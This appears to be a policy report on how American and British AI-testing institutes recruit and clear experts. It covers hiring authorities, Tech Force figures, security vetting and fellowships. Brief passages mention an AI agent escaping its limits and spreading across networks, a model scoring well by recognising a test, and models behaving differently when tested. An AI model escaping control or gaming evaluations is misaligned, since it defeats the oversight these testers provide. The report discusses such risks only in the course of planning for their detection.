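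Under a more generous 2003 law, the Defense Department can hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" without following the usual federal hiring rules, and can make additional payments outside the regular pay range for comparable jobs. CAISI can't use this law because it is part of the Commerce Department. It can bring in guest researchers without any hiring authority, but they are not on the federal payroll, so someone else has to pay them. It can also take staff from universities and nonprofits on assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

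The Institute for Law & AI reports that expedited hiring takes three to six months, while the government-wide average for hiring is 101 days, near the bottom of that range. The comparison is rough, because some expedited appointments need agreements with an outside employer and others need legal review of the duties. But it suggests that a legal exemption from competition saves little time if the agency's own paperwork is slow.

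### Britain's class approvals

Britain's AISI faced a similar problem and asked the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, for help. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Commission to make exceptions to open competition where the needs of the civil service justify them, or where they help people take part in a government employment initiative.

AISI approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024. It wanted to recruit some of the most sought-after people in the world, who it said normally expected to go from application to onboarding in one week. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that AISI's parent department then submitted a business case, arguing mainly that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent strategic goal and that the specialised AI skills it needed did not exist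 elsewhere in government.

The Commission piloted class approvals instead of considering each candidate separately. Under a class approval, it agrees in advance that an organisation may appoint a small number of people without open competition if each appointment stays within set limits. For AISI, the limits covered the type of role and the method of selection, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly to the Commission, which monitored whether it was meeting the conditions. As the Commission gained confidence, it raised the number of exceptions the department could use. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

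This arrangement is clever because the regulator does its slow work once, before any candidate is waiting. American direct hire works similarly. OPM approves an occupation, and agencies then appoint people themselves. The safeguards differ. Direct hire requires public notice but has no general limit on the number of appointments. A class approval limits that number and specifies how AISI must test candidates, but it allows appointments without an open competition.

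The Commission also publishes the exceptions it approves at director level (Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service) and above. The public can therefore see who was appointed to the most senior posts this way, but not most of the scientists and engineers.

It is harder to say how well class approvals have worked. The Commission's account is a regulator's description of its own success, and it doesn't include the total number of AISI's appointments or how long they took. Candidates expected the process to take one week, but it isn't clear whether AISI achieved that. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology adviser, credits the process with letting the institute "compete successfully" for talent, and AISI's hiring record fits that claim. But AISI also advertises posts openly and pays its technical allowance, so class approvals can't be the only reason for that record.

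### Proposals for new American powers

Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood want Congress to consider a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" programme modelled on the Defense Department's power. Agency heads or their chief AI officers could each hire up to 20 AI experts, with the same freedom from hiring rules and flexibility on pay. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, published the proposal.

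The pay flexibility is the more valuable half of the idea, because an agency that could already appoint an engineer quickly would mainly gain the ability to offer higher pay. The brief acknowledges that direct hire already makes it easier to select candidates and says that attracting suitable ones is the greater challenge. It also points out that OPM could make more use of Schedule A without new legislation. But OPM can do little about pay, most of which Congress has set by law.

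Twenty posts would make a real difference to a unit as small as CAISI, if it got them. But the proposal covers people who buy AI systems and build them into government work, as well as people who track what AI can do. If the limit of 20 applied to the whole Commerce Department, CAISI would have to compete for posts with every other office that wanted an AI expert. Congress could avoid this by reserving posts for testing, but the proposal does not reserve any.

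The Institute for Law & AI instead considers how to bring in outside experts within days or weeks during an emergency. Its scenarios include a hostile group using an advanced model to speed up cyberattacks and an AI agent escaping its limits and spreading across networks. The institute argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on the permanent payroll for such events would cost too much, and that most of the relevant people work outside government.

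Its most ambitious recommendation is a national AI reserve corps. The government would recruit experts from companies, universities and nonprofits, clear them for secret work in advance and train them together, perhaps twice a year. They would stay in their normal jobs until called up in a crisis, then serve as special government employees. That status is for people who work no more than 130 days a year, and it carries somewhat lighter conflict-of-interest rules.

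The institute also wants Congress to create an authority for hiring AI security experts in crises, exempt from the competitive procedure and probably from the normal pay rules. Such a law can be as short as about one sentence, like the one that lets the State Department appoint up to 25 cyber staff. OPM could create a new Schedule A exception more quickly, but the normal pay rules would still apply. The institute also suggests letting companies lend staff to agencies, as universities and nonprofits can now, and putting contractors on retainer so that they bill only for the hours they work.

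The plan's weak point is that the reservists might not turn up. A company whose model had just caused an emergency would especially need its best security staff, and the institute acknowledges that employers may resist lending people then. Several researchers at leading AI companies told the institute they would be less likely to join a programme run by the Department of Homeland Security. NIST could run it instead because CAISI has the expertise, but the institute doubts that CAISI has the resources for another large task.

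Company staff could also end up helping to investigate their own employer. The institute thinks short assignments and technical duties reduce this risk, and it suggests time limits, reports to Congress and a ban on policy work. Those safeguards seem sensible but don't fully solve the problem, because even a technical finding about what went wrong can be very valuable to the company. A reserve corps would also only supplement CAISI's permanent staff, who would still have to test each new model in ordinary months and know enough about it to recognise an emergency.

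### Speed and fairness

The slow procedure was meant to prevent favouritism. Before the Pendleton Act of 1883, Americans often got federal jobs through party loyalty or personal connections, a practice known as the spoils system. The act introduced open competition based on qualifications. Salvador and colleagues accept that the detailed rules had this purpose, but say they now merely stall hiring and enable discrimination through diversity programmes.

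There is a good case for keeping some of those rules. Managers in a hurry naturally turn to people they already know. In AI testing, many of those people will have worked at the same few companies, and a government that hires only from that circle may end up with testers who share its assumptions. Public notice gives capable people outside the circle a chance to apply. Direct hire keeps the notice requirement, which adds a few days to the process.

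Rating and ranking, at least as agencies have practised them, are harder to defend because they rely on applicants' assessments of themselves, which are a poor test of merit. An agency would probably choose better and more fairly if it dropped the ranking and gave every serious candidate the same coding task, marked by people who understand it. AISI got its approval on much the same basis, with demanding interviews in place of open competition.

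Veterans' preference is not mainly meant to find the best candidate, and direct hire sets it aside for whole occupations. This affects few veterans in a unit of CAISI's size, but it affects more as agencies use direct hire more widely. The direct-hire authority for AI also covers program analysts, among whom a severe shortage is less plausible than among machine learning engineers. Some veterans have the cyber security experience that testing teams need, so an agency could actively recruit them even when it has no duty to prefer them.

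Open competition doesn't keep politics out either. The essay question about the president's priorities appears in ordinary competitive announcements, and a candidate could reasonably take it as a test of loyalty. Weak protection against dismissal may be a bigger threat to independence. The Institute for Law & AI recommends exempting its proposed crisis staff from the usual rules on termination, so that the government can quickly remove anyone who fails to meet their obligations. That may be acceptable for a few weeks of emergency work, but it would be a bad model for permanent testers, who sometimes have to report that a favoured company's product is dangerous.

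The best compromise for AI testers would combine the public notice of American direct hire with the technical interviews, numerical limit and outside monitoring of AISI's class approvals. The regulator should also publish the number of appointments at every level, which would take almost no effort and would show whether an exception was becoming the normal way to hire.

### An engineer within 60 days

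Suppose CAISI needs an engineer to build and run evaluations who can start within 60 days and stay for two years. The work is full-time and similar to what its existing staff do, and the best candidate may well work at an AI company.

Most of the routes fail on at least one of these points. The ordinary competitive procedure takes 101 days on average. Schedule A's critical need exception allows at most 60 days of work, and its faculty exception requires a university post. The expert authority cannot be used for work that regular employees do. Only the Defense Department can use its highly qualified experts power. A guest researcher would need someone else to pay the salary. An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act typically takes three to six months to arrange and is not open to company staff.

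CAISI should therefore use the AI direct hire authority to give the engineer a two-year term appointment as an IT specialist. It could recruit from any employer, pay up to its usual ceiling and choose the first strong candidate who passes its tests. If it had permanent funding and expected to need the engineer for longer, it could use the same authority to offer a permanent job.

The timetable is still tight, because if the average 46 days pass between acceptance and the first day, only 14 of the 60 days remain for everything before that. The manager would need the hiring committee's approval, the job analysis and a marked-up coding test ready before the 60 days began. CAISI could then advertise for five days, test the best applicants over the next two, interview them by day 10 and make an offer on day 11, leaving the candidate three days to decide. A post that required a new security clearance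 from the first day would almost certainly miss the deadline by any route.

If the paperwork for the two-year appointment fell behind, CAISI could use the critical need exception to appoint the engineer for 30 days, renew once, and finish the paperwork in the meantime. But few people would leave a secure job for a 30-day appointment, so the manager would need to be sure that the longer one was coming.

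## Running a large recruitment drive

The White House can recruit for many agencies at once instead of leaving each to find its own people. It has tried this twice in recent years. President Biden's AI Talent Surge ran from October 2023 until the change of administration in January 2025, and President Trump's Tech Force began in December 2025. Both campaigns mostly filled jobs outside AI monitoring, but they are the best available test of central recruitment because officials gave figures for several stages of each.

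### The AI Talent Surge

Biden's executive order on AI started the surge in AI hiring and set up a task force of White House offices, OPM and other central bodies to coordinate it. Agencies did most of the hiring. The task force gave job seekers a shared application page on the government's AI website and supported job fairs, while OPM granted the direct hire authority for AI posts.

The order also required OPM to work on pooled hiring, as Government Executive reported. In pooled hiring, OPM or a lead agency advertises a job on behalf of several agencies and screens the applicants once. Any of the agencies can then hire from the list of people who passed, called a shared certificate. OPM ran a large hiring action for data scientists as part of the surge.

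In the month after the order, AI applications to the government's technology talent programmes rose by an average of 288%, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The steepest rise, 2,325%, was at the U.S. Digital Service, a White House team of senior technologists. However, only 507 applicants there had relevant expertise, and the service expected to hire only eight AI specialists by May 2024. Ordinary agency hiring had brought in over 150 recruits by the end of March, compared with 22 through the special programmes.

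Agencies' AI hires passed 200 by July 2024, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*, and 250 by November, according to OPM. The White House was aiming for 500 by the end of fiscal year 2025, so agencies were about halfway to the target with ten months left. The task force's report, however, described the 500 as additional to the first 150. On that reading, agencies had made only about a fifth of the planned hires by November.

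The count of hires was also generous. The surge recruited for "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which the task force defined as those whose work is important for successful and responsible AI outcomes. That covers data scientists who build and test models, but also sociologists, product managers, civil rights lawyers and technical recruiters. Agencies reported their own numbers. The target of 500 excluded the Defense Department, which planned to hire more than 9,000 such people by fiscal 2025, though few of them were likely to be machine learning experts.

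Nobody published how many of the recruits tested advanced models. The task force promised that new staff would help make powerful models safe for the public, but its main priorities were using AI in government, making and enforcing AI policy, and supporting research. One of the larger teams, the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, had 15 of its planned 50 members by July 2024. Its members worked on tasks such as forecasting supply chain disruptions and combating fentanyl.

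Bennett (2025), in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, cites several former federal officials who said the Trump administration had quickly pushed out most of the surge's 200 or more recruits. There seems to be no official count. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), it is unclear how many of the recruits the government lost simply because they were easy to remove. Agencies can dismiss new federal employees more easily during their probationary period, which can last up to three years.

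Lawfare reported that in February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, which threatened to remove much of the staff of the AI testing unit that became CAISI. A large recruitment drive increases this risk because it puts many new experts on probation at the same time.

### How Tech Force works

The government lost almost 20,000 technology workers in 2025 because of the Trump administration's cuts, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). That December, OPM launched Tech Force to recruit 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said Tech Force might reach that number by the end of March.

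OPM does the recruiting and screening. The Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, sets out its rules in *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), which describes three screening stages. Applicants take a standardised technical test, then reviewers check their résumés for the required experience, and those who remain have pass-or-fail structured interviews. OPM puts the successful candidates on shared certificates.

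After that, each agency can interview candidates again before choosing whom to hire. It makes the offers, brings people in and pays them from its own budget. Recruits enter through the fellowship exception in Schedule A, normally at GS-14, and agencies can extend their terms to four years in total. They earn $150,000 to $200,000, which is high for early-career federal staff. Partner companies can also nominate their own employees, which raises conflict-of-interest questions.

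An older scheme, the Presidential Management Fellows, gave reason to worry about this division of labour. It also had OPM choose finalists and let agencies decide whether to hire them. In the ten years before it closed in 2025, on average, half the finalists never got a federal job, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

### Where candidates got stuck

In a post cited in Khaleej Times' *Trump's AI hiring campaign* (2025), Kupor said about 25,000 people had expressed interest in Tech Force by late December 2025. The later figures come from officials' statements and an OPM memo.

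| Stage | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed interest | 25,000, later 35,000 | December 2025, early 2026 |
| Applied | Just under 10,000 | March 2026 |
| Passed screening and on a list | 717, later 911 | April, June 2026 |
| Selected by an agency | 180–200 | May 2026 |
| Started work | 10, then about 60, then about 500 | May, June, November 2026 |

More than two-thirds of the people who expressed interest in Tech Force had not applied by March, based on the number of applications reported in Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates for agencies to consider* (2026). Expressing interest takes little effort, so the figure of 25,000 interested people in early headlines was a poor guide to how many engineers the government would get.

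Screening then removed roughly ten of every eleven applicants, which left OPM short. The June lists had 911 people for the 1,000 places in the first cohort. Unless agencies had already taken many names off those lists, they could have hired everyone available and still missed the goal.

The long delays came after screening. OPM closed the first round of applications on February 2 and sent agencies its first lists in March, so central screening took only weeks. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) reported that by late May, agencies had selected about 200 people but only 10 had started. By then, 114 days had passed since applications closed, already more than the 101-day average for an entire federal hire, so central screening had not yet made hiring faster.

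Selection caused part of the delay. More than 500 of the 717 people on the April lists still had no job in late May. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that agencies were not used to hiring from central lists and that their human resources staff were confused about which rules applied. A former White House budget official gives a fuller explanation in the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*. Agencies distrust screening they did not run, so they repeat it. Some ask for candidates and then find that their needs or budgets have changed. Many hiring managers never hear that a list exists, and nothing in the hiring software prompts them to look for one.

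The other delay was between selection and the first day. About 95% of the people agencies had selected by late May were still waiting to start. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained in June that even if Tech Force brought her 300 people, human resources might take a month to bring them on board, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. At the housing department, Eric Sidle was impressed with the candidates and wanted 50 to 100 of them, but his selections had only just reached background checks in May.

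This delay eased later in the year. About 440 more people started between June and November, or nearly 90 a month. But OPM has not published the number of offers or refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how many candidates gave up waiting. In June Kupor asked agencies to track refusals. Publishing those figures would particularly help anyone competing with AI companies for staff.

### The dispute over veterans' preference

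Pete Waterman runs FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud computing services. In July he complained on LinkedIn that Tech Force made his team offer jobs to every veteran before considering anyone else, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026). His agency, the General Services Administration, put him on leave. The agency's head said veterans made up about 30% of its workforce and brought valuable experience. MeriTalk reported that Waterman returned to work in late August.

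Jenny Mattingley, who worked on federal hiring reform at the White House budget office, suggested testing everyone's skills before applying veterans' preference, so that all the veterans who get priority can do the job. The Commerce Department's rules for Tech Force already follow that order, but Waterman's complaint suggests that it doesn't fully solve the problem. For a general software job, choosing first among veterans who have passed a relevant test probably does an agency little harm. But passing a general test doesn't show that someone can do a specialised job, so the manager may have to make offers to several unsuitable people before reaching a suitable one.

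### Is Tech Force working?

In November Scott Kupor said Tech Force was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson promised that it would reach its goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Their optimism has some basis. Tech Force put about 500 people to work in eleven months, twice as many as the AI Talent Surge did in its first year, and its count is harder to inflate because it includes only people who came through one programme.

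The drive was only halfway to its goal nearly eight months after the date Kupor first suggested. It has replaced only a small fraction of the technology workers who left in 2025. Central recruitment seems able to find several hundred competent engineers a year, but agencies are still slow to hire them.

### What a testing body can borrow

CAISI could probably hire software engineers from the Tech Force lists. Most Tech Force jobs are in the 2210 series, which also covers CAISI's research scientists, and the Commerce Department's rules list machine learning as a possible area of work. The June lists had 431 software engineers. A good engineer could help build and maintain the systems that run large evaluations, even without experience testing AI. But ten engineers would cost CAISI $1.5 million to $2 million a year in salaries, up to a fifth of its budget.

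Tech Force's published list of project types does not include AI evaluation, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. The institute thinks evaluation work would fit the programme well and might attract stronger applicants, because it offers national security experience that people can rarely get outside government. Kupor plans to add recruitment tracks for particular departments, like the existing one for NASA. A track for AI testing, shared between CAISI and any other agencies that test models, would be a sensible addition.

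A testing body should also copy an older method in which specialists, instead of human resources staff, judge the applicants. The U.S. Digital Service's *Round Two Pilots* gives results for several agencies, including the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main public health insurance programmes. There, 202 people applied to be data scientists and 19 passed. Managers selected 14 of those 19, or about three-quarters, and 11 accepted. By late May, agencies had selected little more than a quarter of the Tech Force candidates. The comparison is a little unfair to Tech Force, because it was still hiring and because OPM built its lists without firm commitments from agencies to hire, while the health agency had nine vacancies waiting.

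Those commitments may matter as much as the quality of the test. The Federation of American Scientists article recommends that agencies set aside funded posts before advertising, interview on shared days and authorise managers to make an offer within 48 hours. OPM took a step towards this in July by telling agencies to reserve posts for technology specialists in the next year's hiring plans, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026). CAISI could adopt most of these ideas without waiting for a government-wide campaign.

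Recruiting at this scale is much less useful to a testing body, because very few people can design a good evaluation of an advanced model and Tech Force's screening is not built to find them. An applicant who passes a standardised coding test can write sound software but might not notice that a model had got a high score by recognising the test. Tech Force also looks mainly for early-career applicants. Its first recruit had graduated from college the year before, and a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lacked the usual experience of a GS-14. By contrast, NIST asked for peer-reviewed research in its February 2026 vacancy.

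If one in 50 people on the June lists could design such an evaluation, which is probably a generous estimate, that would be 18 people, and every participating agency could make them an offer. Advertising more widely would bring in thousands more applicants, but perhaps only a handful more who could do this work. It would also take up the time of the few people qualified to assess them. The health agency's specialists reviewed about 18 applications for each data scientist who accepted, and at CAISI the reviewers would be the same people who test the models. For its most specialised posts, CAISI would do better to list suitable researchers and approach them directly, while still posting the public notice required for direct hire.

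## Getting experts through security clearance

Many of the researchers CAISI might approach could do most of the job without access to classified information. They can use ordinary computers to run hacking challenges, maintain evaluation software and study whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. A company's unreleased model is commercially confidential but not classified. The AI Security Institute says that only some of its roles require vetting.

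Experts need clearance when a test draws on intelligence or deals with weapons. For example, judging whether a chatbot's instructions for spreading a pathogen would help a particular hostile state requires knowing what that state can already do. The rules are strictest for nuclear weapons, because American law treats most information about their design as classified from the moment anyone produces it. Staff who work with intelligence agencies also need clearance to read the agencies' reports and attend many of their meetings. The Institute for Law & AI expects that experts responding to an AI emergency may need Secret or Top Secret clearance. It thinks agencies should clear these experts even if they might never use the clearance, because nobody can predict what the emergency will involve.

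### The American process

The United States grades classified information by the harm its release could cause. The release of Secret information could cause "serious damage" to national security, and the release of Top Secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified information, usually about intelligence sources and methods, that agencies keep under separate controls. It is not a higher grade, but a person with Top Secret clearance still needs further approval to see it.

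An agency has to sponsor candidates for clearance, because they cannot apply themselves. The intelligence agencies sponsor candidates only after making a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*. The candidate then completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances and drug use. Missing fingerprints or an incomplete form can send a case back, and each rejection takes an average of 12.5 days to resolve, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee vetting. About 3% of cases were sent back in the spring of 2026.

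Investigators then check the answers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles most cases, and its investigators may interview the candidate's family, friends, employers and neighbours. An adjudicator weighs the whole record and decides whether to grant the clearance.

If the job involves SCI, the agency must also nominate the person for a further review. In March 2026, an industry representative complained to NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the government on contractor security, that the armed services had made no progress in over a year on an inefficient nomination process. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test or a psychological examination. Their whole process takes nine to twelve months on average, and an existing clearance may not shorten it.

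### How long it takes

The latest complete government-wide figures cover January to March 2026 and measure the time from when an agency starts collecting a candidate's information to when it records a final decision. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported slightly more recent figures for contractors' staff.

| Measure | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Government-wide, fastest 90% of cases, January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
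| Government-wide, fastest 90% of cases, April–June 2026 (projected) | 82 days | 146 days |
| Official target | 40 days | 75 days |
| Contractors' staff, all cases, April–June 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |

The government-wide figures group Secret clearances with other moderate-risk cases, and Top Secret clearances with other high-risk ones. Waits for the high-risk group have fallen far below the 220 days reported in the summer of 2025. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, found that agencies had understated how long clearances took in much of the data they reported for 2020 to 2024. Agencies say they corrected their method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward, so that error should not explain the recent fall in waits. The fall may not last, though, because the number of pending investigations rose again in the spring.

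Neither set of figures quite fits a scientist joining CAISI, who would be a federal employee but might not be cleared quickly. The government-wide average excludes the slowest 10% of cases, and a researcher with a foreign spouse and a decade of international collaborations is more likely than most to be among them. A manager might plan on five months for a straightforward Top Secret clearance and at least eight for a complicated one. In 2025, the Institute for Law & AI said that a clearance with SCI access took at least six months and commonly a year or more.

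Adjudication often takes longer than the investigation. For contractors' staff seeking Top Secret clearance, the investigation averaged 97 days and adjudication another 126. The Institute for Law & AI recommends paying for more investigators, but given these figures, more adjudicators would probably help at least as much.

### Starting early and changing agencies

About 80% of new staff start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). They start after a preliminary determination based on fingerprints, a clean form and the most revealing record checks. In the spring of 2026, this determination took 11 days for moderate-risk posts and 24 for high-risk ones. The 80% figure is tentative, since only about half of agencies had supplied data the quarter before.

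Someone with permission to start work still needs a clearance to read secrets. An agency can grant an interim clearance, which lasts until the final decision. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that interim clearances can save several months. However, some agencies rarely grant them, and others restrict the holder's work so heavily that there is little point. Not all hires get to start early, either. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

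Hiring someone who is already cleared can still be slow, even with reciprocity, in which one agency accepts another's clearance. A transfer takes about two days within the Defense Department, but it can take weeks or months between agencies, even when the person's clearance is higher than the new job requires, because agencies interpret the standards differently. A CAISI manager who finds a cleared engineer at another agency should ask about the transfer before promising a start date.

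Clearance holders used to be reinvestigated every few years. The government has largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert security staff to possible problems, and it retired the periodic reinvestigations in June 2026. The newer system should catch problems sooner, but an alert can also hold up someone who has done nothing wrong. Contractors complain that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project, and that nobody will tell them how long resolving the alert will take.

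### Vetting in Britain

AISI's job adverts mention three levels of vetting. The Counter Terrorism Check is for people who work near public figures or at sensitive sites, and gives no access to secrets. The Security Check covers regular access to secret information, and Developed Vetting covers regular access to top secret information. The residence periods below are AISI's, and the targets come from *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* by the NAO, Britain's public spending auditor.

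| Level | Recent UK residence usually needed | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| Counter Terrorism Check | 2 years or more | 85% of cases in 25 days |
| Security Check | 2 years or more | 85% of cases in 25 days |
| Developed Vetting | 10 years or more | 85% of cases in 95 days |

In Britain, as in America, the employer sponsors the candidate, who fills in a questionnaire. A central service, UK Security Vetting, then checks criminal, financial and security records. Developed Vetting adds a long interview about the candidate's private life and a closer look at their finances.

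The service has missed these targets badly in the past. In April 2022 it completed only 7% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days, and that September it completed 15% of the simpler cases within 25 days. It recovered after a rescue programme and now consistently meets its targets, according to the minister responsible, Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. Outsiders cannot check this in detail, because Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, replied to a question about the longest recent waits by saying that the government does not disclose granular performance data. Departments can ask for faster handling of up to 3% of their requests, which could help AISI with a few critical recruits.

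Some posts require clearance even though much of the work appears to be unclassified. The scientist hired for AISI's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* vacancy would forecast AI progress, interview experts, analyse evaluation results and brief senior decision-makers. The post requires a Security Check and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting later. A scientist who has just moved to London would usually have to wait about two years to qualify, even with a visa sponsored by AISI.

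The residence rule also affects British citizens. Someone who grew up in Leeds and then spent five years at an AI company in San Francisco has the experience AISI wants, but may not have enough recent UK residence for a Security Check. The word "usually" in AISI's guidance leaves some room for exceptions, so such a candidate should ask about one before giving up.

### The citizenship problem

Under American law, agencies can sometimes hire non-citizens, though CAISI does not. However, only US citizens can hold a security clearance, whether they work for an agency or a contractor, so even permanent residents are ineligible. An agency could therefore lawfully hire a Canadian to test models but be unable to clear that person for secret work.

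Nobody seems to have published a count of non-citizen AI researchers in the United States, so estimates are indirect. Non-citizens made up nearly half of AI-relevant PhD graduates according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), and a majority according to Lawfare. The figures probably differ because the sources count different degrees as AI. Among full-time graduate students in AI-related fields, 70% come from abroad, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*.

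The same article estimates that people on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, make up only 4.3% of the country's AI workforce. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers a much wider range of jobs than research and leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas.

Birthplace figures overstate how many experts the citizenship rule excludes, because some immigrants become citizens and naturalised citizens can get clearances. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* found, using data from 2022, that some 70% of leading AI researchers in the country were born or educated abroad. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reported that all 11 researchers whom Meta first named to its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were immigrants. The rule probably excludes about half of new PhDs and a smaller, unknown share of established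 researchers.

Britain's emphasis on residence seems better suited to this field. Residence matters because investigators cannot easily check a life spent elsewhere, and people can overcome that difficulty by staying in the country. A French scientist who has lived in London for three years could probably pass a Security Check, but one who has lived in Boston for 15 years could not hold even a Secret clearance without becoming an American citizen.

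### Foreign ties, drugs and investments

Naturalised citizens may still face longer checks because of their ties abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States has been good at keeping the leading Chinese-origin AI researchers already there, many of whom presumably have parents or old classmates in China. Under guidelines from the US Director of National Intelligence, a foreign relative or friend does not automatically disqualify a candidate. Adjudicators consider how close the relationship is, which country is involved, and whether a foreign government could use the tie to put pressure on the candidate. This takes time, particularly when the candidate is an academic who has worked with people in several countries.

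Under the guidelines, a substantial stake in a foreign business may count against a candidate if it exposes them to influence or creates a conflict of interest, but a small or routine holding usually does not. A founder's stake in a Shenzhen start-up would probably cause trouble, while an ordinary pension fund with some foreign shares should cause little. Shares in American AI companies raise an ethics problem, which officials handle separately from clearance.

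Adjudicators judge past drug use by how recent and frequent it was and whether it is likely to happen again. According to the Institute for Law & AI, agencies apply these criteria very differently. Some tolerate almost no past use, while others discount anything from several years ago. They occasionally make exceptions for people they badly need, but without consistent standards. Past drug use is a particular obstacle to recruiting from Silicon Valley, and candidates may not realise that marijuana use matters, since most states now allow it in at least some circumstances. The institute suggests ignoring older use by experts who pose little risk, which seems sensible for people whose main qualification is rare technical skill.

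Candidates should not hide anything the security forms ask about, such as drug use or relatives abroad. Intelligence agencies' polygraph examiners may ask about false statements on the forms as well as about drugs. Agencies could help by offering candidates a confidential conversation with a security officer before they resign from a company job. At present, a candidate may give up a very large salary without knowing whether a cousin abroad will delay clearance by a week or by six months.

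### Working around the wait

The cheapest remedy is to start people on unclassified work. A new scientist can build test software, run published benchmarks and learn how the team operates while the investigation continues. This works well at a body like CAISI, where plenty of useful work is unclassified, but less well for a biologist whose whole job is to compare models' answers with classified threat assessments. If clearance is eventually denied, the agency has a scientist who can do only part of the job.

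Splitting the team goes further by letting some people work without clearance permanently. Uncleared engineers could build an evaluation with harmless sample questions, and cleared colleagues could run it with the real ones. However, the cleared staff may see that a test is failing and be unable to explain why to the person who wrote it. They also become a bottleneck if there are only two or three of them. AISI can use this arrangement to employ foreign scientists. At CAISI, which hires only citizens, it would mainly help with people still waiting for clearance and with outside collaborators.

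A reserve of cleared experts, like the one the Institute for Law & AI proposes for emergencies, would let agencies clear people before they are needed, when the wait does little harm. A first Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency more than $5,000, so clearing 100 people would cost over $500,000, or 5% of CAISI's annual budget, not counting training or pay.

CAISI could also hire reservists into ordinary full-time posts, which would make the expense easier to justify. Former testers would be obvious candidates, but the government should sign them up promptly, because contractors' staff generally need a new clearance after more than 24 months without access to classified information. Keeping the reserve cleared would take some effort, because security staff already struggle to resolve alerts about people who have changed employers.

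None of this helps non-citizens, but a 1995 executive order lets an agency give a foreign national with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific project. The information can be no more sensitive than what the United States could release to the person's own country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. This could work for a British virologist reviewing one set of tests, but it would do little for a Chinese citizen, however distinguished. The agency would also have to do much of the work of a full clearance for far less access. For most CAISI posts, it is better to start with unclassified work and reserve limited access for the occasional irreplaceable specialist.

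### What is left of a two-year term

Suppose a scientist joins CAISI for two years, or 730 days. The job involves some classified work, and vetting begins on the first day. The table shows how much of the term remains when the scientist receives clearance.

| Case | Wait | Days left | Share of term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, government-wide projection | 82 days | 648 | 89% |
| Top Secret, government-wide projection | 146 days | 584 | 80% |
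| Top Secret, average for contractors' staff | 243 days | 487 | 67% |
| Top Secret with SCI, taking a full year | 365 days | 365 | 50% |

People often spend the last two months of a term handing over work and finding their next job. In the slowest case, a two-year appointment would therefore include about ten months of full classified work. On a one-year fellowship, even the 243-day wait would leave only four months of the term.

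CAISI could recover some of this time by starting vetting as soon as the candidate accepts the offer. An average of 46 days pass between acceptance and the first day of work, so a 146-day Top Secret case would finish on day 100 of the job and leave 630 days, or 86% of the term.

The agency could instead delay the start date until the clearance came through. The scientist would then have the full 730 days for classified work, but CAISI would have an empty post for five to eight months, and the scientist's current employer would have that time to make a better offer. Unless almost the whole job is classified, it is better to bring the scientist in early and accept a shorter period of classified work.

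## Placing experts through fellowships

An agency that cannot hire an expert directly may be able to host one through a fellowship. Tour-of-duty fellowship programmes recruit specialists, teach them how government works and help them find a host, which may be an agency, a committee or a legislator's office. Nonprofits run the two best-documented American schemes for AI policy, TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship, and pay the fellows, so the host gets a specialist for about a year at little cost to its budget.

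### From application to last day

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's timetable for its 2027 fellows. Applicants had until August 30, 2026 to answer written questions. Horizon then interviewed candidates, checked references and set a short paid work test, aiming to make most offers by the end of November.

From January to March, the new fellows train part-time and online, so they can keep their jobs. They study how the federal government operates and practise writing memos. The training ends with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they approach possible hosts. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and prepares fellows for interviews, but the fellow and the host have to choose each other. Most fellows receive several offers.

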